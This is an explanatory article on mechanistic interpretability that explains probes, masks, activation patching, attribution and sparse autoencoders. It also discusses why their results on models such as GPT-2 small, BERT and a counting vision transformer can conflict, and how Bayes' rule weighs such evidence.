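# Weighing Conflicting Evidence from Several Interpretability Methods

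## Five kinds of interpretability method and how each works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. Researchers use several kinds of tool, which can give different answers about the same network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts the objects in an image. A simple classifier could recover the count with more than 90% accuracy from the network's final-layer activations (the numbers that layer computes) at the objects' positions. Yet when they replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same.

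*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models doing arithmetic. A classifier could detect an incoming carry from the activations, but pushing the activations along the classifier's direction at one token and one layer was not enough to control the answer.

To judge what role those activations play, a researcher with both results needs to know what each tool computes. Most of the tools belong to one of five families: probes, masks, activation patching, attribution and dictionary features.

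### The network and the task

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model and common test case. The vector at each position passes through a series of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

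A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as follows, leaving out normalisation:

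$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Each block only adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the starting vector plus all the blocks' outputs. A researcher can therefore remove or swap a single term of this sum, and later blocks will compute from the altered stream. Finally, the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

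In the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to ...", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. The main outcome measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure leaves out every other word the model might produce, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

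Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit. Researchers can treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small subgraph that they think produces some behaviour. This one contains 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the weight that the name mover heads would give to "John". The name movers then put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes heads with smaller roles, such as backup heads that take over when researchers remove the name movers.

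To find out what a circuit does alone, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing each outside component's output with a stand-in value. Zero ablation uses zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average of their inputs, so they used mean ablation instead. They replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammatical form but three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop; Carol gave a drink to". This average preserves information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice.

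### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. Training needs a set of example inputs, the activation vector $h$ that each one produces at a chosen layer and position, and a label for the property of interest. A linear probe computes

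$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $g$ turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the prediction error. The result is an accuracy on examples held back from training. For a yes-or-no property the fitted weights also give a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it raises the probe's score. Some researchers use a small nonlinear network in place of the linear map. Others skip the fitting and take the mean activation of the "yes" examples minus the mean of the "no" examples as the direction.

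For the shop sentence, a researcher could label each example by whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned, record the 768 numbers at the final "to" after each of the twelve layers, and fit one probe per layer. A plot of accuracy against layer would show where the property becomes linearly readable. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio applied this procedure to image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth.

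Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, trained a linear classifier to predict GPT-2 small's failures on the indirect-object task from the residual stream entering layer 8. They used 300 sentences, and the model named the right person in 239 and failed on the other 61. Given one failed and one successful sentence, the classifier rated the failed one more likely to fail about 93% of the time.

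### Masks

A mask is a set of gates, one for each component or each edge of the network, with values between 0 and 1. With gate $m_i$ the output of component $i$ becomes

$$m_i h_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde{h}_i$$

where $\tilde{h}_i$ is a stand-in of the kind used in ablation. A gate at 1 leaves the component alone, and a gate at 0 ablates it. The network's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates. A typical objective is

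$$\min_m \; D\big(f(x), f_m(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

in which $D$ measures how far the masked network's output $f_m(x)$ departs from the full network's output $f(x)$, averaged over examples of the task. The second term is a sparsity penalty. Closing a gate pays off when the saving in penalty exceeds the added mismatch, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer gates open. The gates take fractional values during training because gradient descent needs something it can change by small steps. Researchers round them to 0 or 1 afterwards, and the open gates mark out a circuit.

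For the shop sentence, this could mean training 144 gates, one per head, on many sentences of the same pattern, with the three-name averages as stand-ins. This would produce a short list of heads that keep "Mary" ahead of "John" by roughly the usual margin when all the other heads are ablated. Barez and colleagues describe two methods with finer masks. Edge Pruning puts the gates on connections, and the other method uses gates at several scales, from whole blocks down to single neurons.

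A mask can be trained to preserve something other than the network's output, such as a probe's score. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from an existing probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They gave each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary for the probe's layer a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights under a sparsity penalty to reproduce the probe's score. Thirty features ended with a weight above 0.5. This mask picks out the features behind the probe's score. A mask would have to be trained on the model's answers to pick out the parts behind its behaviour.

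### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took in another run of the same network. The method needs two inputs that differ in a chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build the second input for the indirect-object task by changing the repeated name. The clean prompt is then "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The procedure takes three runs:

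1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value, and let the later layers compute from there.

With LD for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the normalised effect of the patch is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

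If LD were 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching one head, the effect would be 0.5, meaning that patching that head alone closes half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Repeating the third run for every component gives the effect of each one.

These steps describe denoising, in which a clean value enters a corrupted run. Noising goes the other way and puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not mirror images. Suppose an output depends on two components jointly. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run achieves nothing while the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour. Their guide treats ablation as a form of patching that needs no second prompt:

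| Procedure | Value inserted | Run that receives it | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Activation from the clean run | Corrupted | Behaviour returns |
| Noising | Activation from the corrupted run | Clean | Behaviour breaks |
| Zero ablation | Zero | Clean | Behaviour breaks |
| Mean ablation | Average over a dataset | Clean | Behaviour breaks |
| Gaussian noise patching | Activation from the clean run | Clean prompt with random noise added to its input vectors | Behaviour returns |

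Patching traces only the difference between two inputs, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what it can detect. Changing the giver from John to Mary changes the answer and moves it from the first name in the sentence to the second. The prompt "John and Mary went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to" also changes the answer but keeps it as the first name. Using three unrelated names removes the repeated name, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing all the names to find every relevant component. Some settings already provide a pair of inputs. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, uses a preferred answer and a rejected one.

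Patching a component changes the input to everything after it. Path patching changes only chosen connections, so one target receives the new value and the other components receive the old one. Wang and colleagues used it to build their circuit backwards from the output. They took activations from three-name sentences and inserted them along the direct path from each head to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), and these were the name movers. It rose for two others, which means those heads normally lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's. They then searched one step further back for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. An automated version, ACDC, works back through the whole graph and deletes every edge whose patch changes the outcome by less than a set threshold.

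### Attribution

Patching 144 heads one at a time takes 144 extra runs for each pair of sentences. Attribution methods instead estimate importance from gradients. Many began as ways of scoring the inputs to a single decision, but the same calculation works on internal activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) links the spread of these methods to the rise of networks too large for older techniques.

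Let $M$ be the outcome measure, here the logit difference. Its gradient with respect to an activation $h$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes as each entry of $h$ moves slightly. A first-order Taylor expansion extends that rate in a straight line from the clean value to the corrupted one:

$$M(h_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx M(h_{\text{clean}}) + \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}})$$

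The estimated drop in $M$ from noising this component is therefore the gradient times the activation difference:

$$s = \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Attribution patching multiplies each difference in activation by the gradient at that entry and adds the products. Suppose a head's output differs between the two shop sentences in only two entries, by 1 and −2, and the gradients there are 0.5 and −0.25. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the method predicts that patching the head would lower the logit difference by 1. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to the connections, or edges, in the network. Two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients are enough to score every edge.

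A straight line can be a poor guide when the outcome levels off. Take a toy measure that rises one for one with $h$ until $h = 1$ and stays flat after that. With a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0, the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the estimate is zero, although patching would lower the measure by 1. Integrated gradients, a method that Sharkey and colleagues credit to Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), averages the gradient along the whole line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

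$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case the average gradient is ½, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to $M(x) - M(x')$. Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a modest number of steps. A method called EAP-IG combines this averaging with edge attribution.

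Some rankings use the gradient alone. Tiwari and colleagues scored each dictionary feature by the average size of the gradient of the model's logit difference ("True" minus "False") with respect to that feature. This measures how sensitive the output is to the feature, without comparing the input to a second one.

### Dictionary features

Training a probe requires a property chosen in advance, and patching requires a list of components to test. Dictionary learning starts from the activations and searches for the units themselves. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions from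 a large set, and it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

over activations from a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero on any given token. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually hold the columns $d_i$ at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, with no gain in sparsity. In another version, the top-$k$ autoencoder, only the $k$ largest entries survive and the penalty is unnecessary.

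Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a description of it. The reconstruction is approximate. In the Gemma autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used, the rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. A related tool, the transcoder, uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers can replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and use attribution to link the features into a graph for a single prompt.

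Features can serve as the components in any of the other methods. For example, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ is approximately a sum of feature contributions, $w^\top h \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i)$. A researcher can also ablate feature $i$ by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this on the indirect-object task. Their autoencoder turns the 768 numbers entering layer 8 of GPT-2 small into 24,576 features, and they compared each feature's strength on the 61 failed and 239 successful sentences. The feature that differed most was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the failures and 3 of the successes, and almost inactive unless the object being given was "the keys". The model again did poorly on sentences about "the keys" when they drew new sets with five random seeds, although this feature ranked first in only one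 of the five. A classifier using the 100 most discriminating features predicted failure about as well as one trained on the raw activations. They then subtracted the "cryptographic keys" feature at every position of the 45 sentences where it was active, and accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

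## What each method measures, and when two results contradict each other

The "cryptographic keys" feature was active on most of GPT-2 small's failures at the indirect-object task, but subtracting it did not restore the right answers. These findings are compatible because a feature can be active during failures without causing them, and only the subtraction tests whether it causes them. Many apparent conflicts between interpretability methods likewise arise because the methods measure different quantities.

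### Estimands

The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state theirs, because words such as "mechanism" and "feature" stand for different quantities in different papers. Each of the five families has its own:

| Family | Estimand | Choices that fix its value |
|---|---|---|
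| Probes | Highest accuracy that any classifier of a given type can reach in predicting a label from the activations at one site | Label, site, type of classifier, inputs |
| Masks | Smallest set of components that keeps the output close to the full model's when stand-in values replace all the others | Stand-in values, measure of closeness, sparsity penalty |
| Activation patching | Average change in an outcome when one activation takes its value from another run | Pair of inputs, noising or denoising, outcome measure |
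| Attribution | Gradient of the outcome, often multiplied by the distance from a reference point or averaged along a path from it | Reference point, path, outcome measure |
| Dictionary features | Set of directions that best reconstructs the activations under a given sparsity penalty | Dictionary size, penalty, training text |

For probing and patching, the difference is easy to see in symbols:

$$\text{decodability} = \max_{g \in G} P\big(g(h) = c\big)$$

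$$\text{patching effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[M(x \mid do(h := h')) - M(x)\big]$$

As before, $h$ is the activation and $M$ is the outcome measure. The label is $c$, the set of allowed classifiers is $G$, and $do(h := h')$ means patching $h$ with the value $h'$. The layers after $h$ affect the patching effect but not the decodability, which would stay the same even if all of those layers were deleted.

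### The causal ladder

The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
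|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents refusal here, or computes it here |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
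| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change in the activations would have caused a refusal? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

A layer's activations might predict refusal accurately only because an earlier layer encodes some other property of the prompt, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both those activations and the refusal. Researchers can rule this out by intervening on the layer, but not by prediction alone.

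Probes and dictionary features show associations, while patching and masks use interventions. Joshi and colleagues also class input attribution as association. That is debatable for gradients with respect to an internal activation, since they measure how fast the output would change under a very small intervention.

They also hold that ordinary patching does not reach the counterfactual rung, because a counterfactual requires a model of which hidden factors stay fixed. This seems too strict for raw activations. The prompt and the weights determine every value the network computes, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives the counterfactual output. The requirement matters more for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody has a complete account of how the concept relates to the activations.

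The same authors had language models compare the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording belonged to a higher rung than the method. Typically, the evidence came from patching a component, but the paper said that the component "encodes" something or claimed to have found "the circuit". The figure drops to 47% if such phrases are treated as convention. The annotating models agreed only moderately, so both percentages are rough.

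### Amnesic probing

Well before the current tools existed, researchers distinguished between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this distinction on BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and projected the activations to remove the probe's directions. Then they trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

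BERT's normal word-prediction accuracy in this set-up was 94%. The results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
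| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than the random control. Joshi and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect, which is the opposite of the published result. The dependency result is weaker than it looks because 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations were removed, and random removal was almost as harmful.

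Elazar and colleagues found no correlation, across six properties, between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction after a property was removed. Six properties are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a decodable property can be unimportant at a given site. These removals took place at the top of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed properties layer by layer, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

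### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang compared decoding with patching at each token and layer of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses CLS to produce its answer.

The experiment used a 12-layer network that was already trained on photographs and trained it further to count from 1 to 10. The data were 1,000 synthetic images, 100 for each count, containing squares that fill one patch and rectangles that fill three. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test set, which was a quarter of the images.

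In the main example, the clean image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the network answers 2. The corrupted image lacks B, and the answer is 1. Huang and Chang ran six experiments at every layer, patching three locations in both directions. They measured the logit of 2 minus the logit of 1.

| Location | Two-object run into one-object run | One-object run into two-object run | Layers where the answer flipped |
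|---|---|---|---|
| B's position, empty in the corrupted image | 1 becomes 2 | 2 becomes 1 | Early |
| A's position, the same square in both images | 1 becomes 2 | 2 becomes 1 | Middle |
| CLS | 1 becomes 2 | 2 becomes 1 | Final |

The result for A is surprising because the same square is at A in both images. By the middle layers, the activation at A must contain some information about the rest of the picture.

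Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from one object token, the CLS token or one background token per image. Accuracy was low for all three in the early layers. In the middle layers it rose above 90% for CLS but climbed slowly for object tokens, which passed 90% only in the final layers. So patching object tokens changed the answer while the count was weakly decodable from them, and stopped changing it once the count was highly decodable. The count was highly decodable from CLS several layers before patching CLS had any effect.

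Tests on images with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens carry a rough count. In one test, the clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's token at layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. When the corrupted image kept the two squares instead, patching both of their tokens restored the answer to 3. With four objects, none of the combinations tested restored the full count. The paper reports the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

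Their tentative explanation is that attention moves information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers. Changing the object tokens there changes the answer, even though each one holds only a little information about the count. CLS already holds a fairly accurate count by then, but attention is still writing to it, which weakens the effect of patching it. By the final layers the transfer is finished, and only CLS affects the answer.

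The architecture explains part of this. After the last attention step, no information can pass from an object token to CLS, so patching an object token at that depth could not have changed the answer. The middle-layer results also conflict less than they seem to, because the probe had to pick one of ten counts, whereas the patch only had to change whether the model favored 1 or 2. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, with 768 numbers per activation, which may have lowered their accuracy.

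### What each combination could mean

A probe can succeed or fail, and an intervention at the same site can change the output or leave it alone. Each of the four combinations has several possible explanations:

| | Intervention changes the output | Intervention leaves the output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | Later layers use the property; they use something correlated with it at the same site; the patch replaced the whole state and changed much else besides | The property is a by-product; later layers have finished with it, or take it up only further on; they read a different direction; a parallel route supplies the same information; the edit was too small or produced an unnatural activation |
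| **Probe fails** | The code is nonlinear or spread over several tokens; the site holds an intermediate quantity that does not match the label; the probe had too little data; the intervention did general damage | The property is absent or unused here; the researchers chose the wrong site; both tests were too weak |

Even when both tests succeed, they may support only a modest conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that reason in text before answering. Swapping the model's full state just before it named a candidate answer often changed which candidate it named, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. The state just before a word has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word, so an effect on the next word is close to guaranteed. An effect on the final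 answer would have been much stronger evidence of a decision.

A probe that succeeds at every layer also cannot show at which layers a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. Intervening along a vision-language direction, however, had its largest effect at layer 5.

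Most recent examples fall in the top right cell, where the probe succeeds and the intervention does nothing or very little. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in all four models it examined, but in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions only weakly affected the predicted words. In a recurrent puzzle-solving network, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ablating the features that probes identified had weak effects, or about the same effects as ablating random features. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap for their truthfulness probe.

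In one case, two results conflicted because the model used the information later than it encoded it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect. Injecting the same activation difference past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect, and the change set in near layer 36. This delay did not occur when the text stated the partner's expertise outright. The same model had generated the test conversations, so it may partly have been recognising its own writing.

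Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a comparable delay during training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints, at eight points in training. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every size. Xun then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations at the same site. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, this had no more effect than adding a random direction. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way, and in one it moved the answer the right way. By chance alone, about two of the 48 results would fall outside the range expected from random directions.

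Xun describes these variables as readable before they become causal, but most of them never became causal during training. The study also cannot rule out small effects, since the noise level was about 0.03 logits in the two largest models and the largest change anywhere was 0.016. It tested only one kind of edit, at one site at a time.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that a probe's score and a model's output can depend on different features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised the probe's score and which raised the logit of the next token. They ablated the features that contributed only to the score, and separately those that contributed only to the logit. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the probe-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Ablating the token-only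 features changed the token every time and moved the score by less than 1.

The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Ablating its probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same ablation did not change the truthfulness score. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features that contributed to both targets sharply lowered both scores and changed the token in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness.

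Cases where the probe fails and the intervention works are rarer, and the middle layers of the counting network are the clearest example here. Elazar and colleagues wrote that a model cannot use a property that a probe can predict only at chance. This need not hold for a linear probe, because the later layers are nonlinear and combine several positions, so they can extract information that the probe cannot.

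### Disagreement among attribution methods

Methods within a single family can also estimate different quantities, and input attribution is a well-studied example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

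Two results can disagree because they use different baselines. A baseline is the reference input chosen to represent the absence of information. Suppose a model outputs the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.4. Integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of +0.4 against a black baseline of 0, and −0.1 against an average baseline of 0.5. Both scores are correct, because each measures the pixel's difference from the baseline used.

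Another source is the value function, which specifies what the model's output would be if it had only some of the inputs. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that count as present and $\bar S$ the rest. There are three common choices:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

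The single-reference version fills in the absent inputs from one baseline, and the interventional version averages over many baselines. The conditional version averages over the values the absent inputs tend to take, given the present ones. The interventional and conditional versions agree in general only when the inputs are statistically independent.

For example, suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, $f(x) = x_1$, and the two inputs are always equal in the data and average 0. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in $v$ when that input joins the set, over all orders of joining. At (1, 1), the interventional function gives the first input a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. The conditional function gives each ½, because knowing either input is enough to determine the output. The interventional scores describe what the model computes, while the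 conditional scores also reflect the correlation in the data.

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for deciding whether a disagreement is substantive:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number, and use the same units, such as pixels or words.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
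4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no difference that explains it.

When two methods differ in value function, baseline, path or perturbations, their disagreement can still reveal something about the model, so it goes too far to attribute the disagreement only to those choices. Consider $f(x) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the inputs ⅔ and ⅓, and the single-reference Shapley value gives ½ each. The two methods would agree exactly if the model added up separate contributions from each input, so their disagreement shows that the inputs interact.

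### Pairs of results that do contradict each other

If a difference in estimands could explain away any conflict, no result would ever count against another. But some pairs of results cannot both be right, most obviously when both are estimates of the same quantity:

- Attribution patching predicts a large effect for a head, and patching that head with the same inputs and outcome measure has none. The attribution score was an approximation to the patching effect, so the patching result stands.
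- A learned mask is said to preserve the behaviour, but ablating everything outside it, with the same stand-in values and examples, destroys the behaviour. This can happen when researchers round fractional gates to 0 or 1.
- One linear probe is at chance and another reaches 95% on the same activations, labels and test examples. Decodability is the best accuracy available, so the weaker probe was badly trained.
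- KernelSHAP, a regression method for computing Shapley values, disagrees with the exact calculation although it used every possible mask and the same interventional value function. The two are mathematically equal under those conditions, so one computation contains an error.

Results with different estimands can also conflict if one places a logical limit on the other. Because a network computes each layer from the one before, information about a property that is decodable at layer 9 must exist somewhere in layer 5, provided nothing was added in between. Decoding the property at layer 9 therefore contradicts a claim that layer 5 contains no information about it, but not a finding that a linear probe failed at one position in layer 5. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from a layer, probes on later layers often recovered much of it, so the removal had been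 incomplete.

Replacing the activations at every position in a layer with those from another run must reproduce the other run's output from that point on. If it doesn't, the software has a bug. Checks like this keep researchers from mistaking a broken tool for a null result. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports that its steering setup failed a check set in advance, and it draws no causal conclusion from the steering in either direction.

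More often, the conflict is between a result and a claim. "The model uses this direction, at this layer, to produce this behaviour" implies that changing the direction should change the behaviour. If a sensitive intervention has no effect, that is evidence against the claim, however accurate the probe is. Someone can defend the claim with one of the explanations in the table above, but each can be tested with a further experiment. If the model starts using the property at a later layer, intervening there should change the behaviour, as it did for the partner's expertise. If later layers read a different direction, patching the whole activation should change the behaviour even though changing the single direction did not. If a parallel route supplies the information, ablating both routes should have an effect that ablating either one alone does not.

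The same approach would help with the counting network. Huang and Chang's probes had to predict the exact count, and the middle-layer object tokens may clearly distinguish one object from two but not, say, seven from eight. A probe trained only on images with one or two objects would test this. High accuracy in the middle layers would remove the mismatch for that pair of images, while low accuracy would suggest a nonlinear code or information spread across several tokens.

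## How much one result should change belief

A probe trained only on images with one or two objects might reach high accuracy in the middle layers of the counting network. The more often a probe would do equally well in a network that never learned to count, the less this result should raise confidence that training taught those layers to count. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the size of the increase.

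### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let $H$ be a claim, such as "this network contains this mechanism", and let $E$ be an experimental result. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds on the claim after the result equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. Odds of $a$ to $b$ correspond to a probability of $a/(a+b)$.

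Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and can choose between a lenient and a strict version of a method:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results in networks with the mechanism | 90% | 70% |
| Positive results in networks without it | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.5 | 14 |
| Belief after a positive result | 27% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.25 | 0.32 |
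| Belief after a negative result | 6% | 7% |

Counting gives the same figures. Among 500 networks, 100 have the mechanism and 400 lack it. The lenient version gives 90 true positives and 240 false ones, so only 90 of its 330 positives are right. The strict version gives 70 true positives and 20 false ones, so 70 of its 90 positives are right.

The strict version of a method misses more mechanisms, but its positive results are much stronger evidence. The strength of a positive result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Since the true-positive rate can't exceed 100%, a method with a 60% false-positive rate never gives a ratio above 1.67. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would multiply the ratio by five if the true-positive rate stayed the same.

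The probability after a positive result also depends on the prior. If one attention head in 100 plays the role a researcher is looking for, the odds for any given head start at 1 to 99. A positive result from the strict version raises them to 14 to 99, a probability of about 12%.

Researchers have to estimate both rates on networks where they already know the answer, because a score on the model under study does not provide either one.

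### Networks that lack the mechanism

The simplest way to get a network without a learned mechanism is to give it random weights. If researchers use this network as a null model by running their whole analysis on it, any mechanism they find is a false positive.

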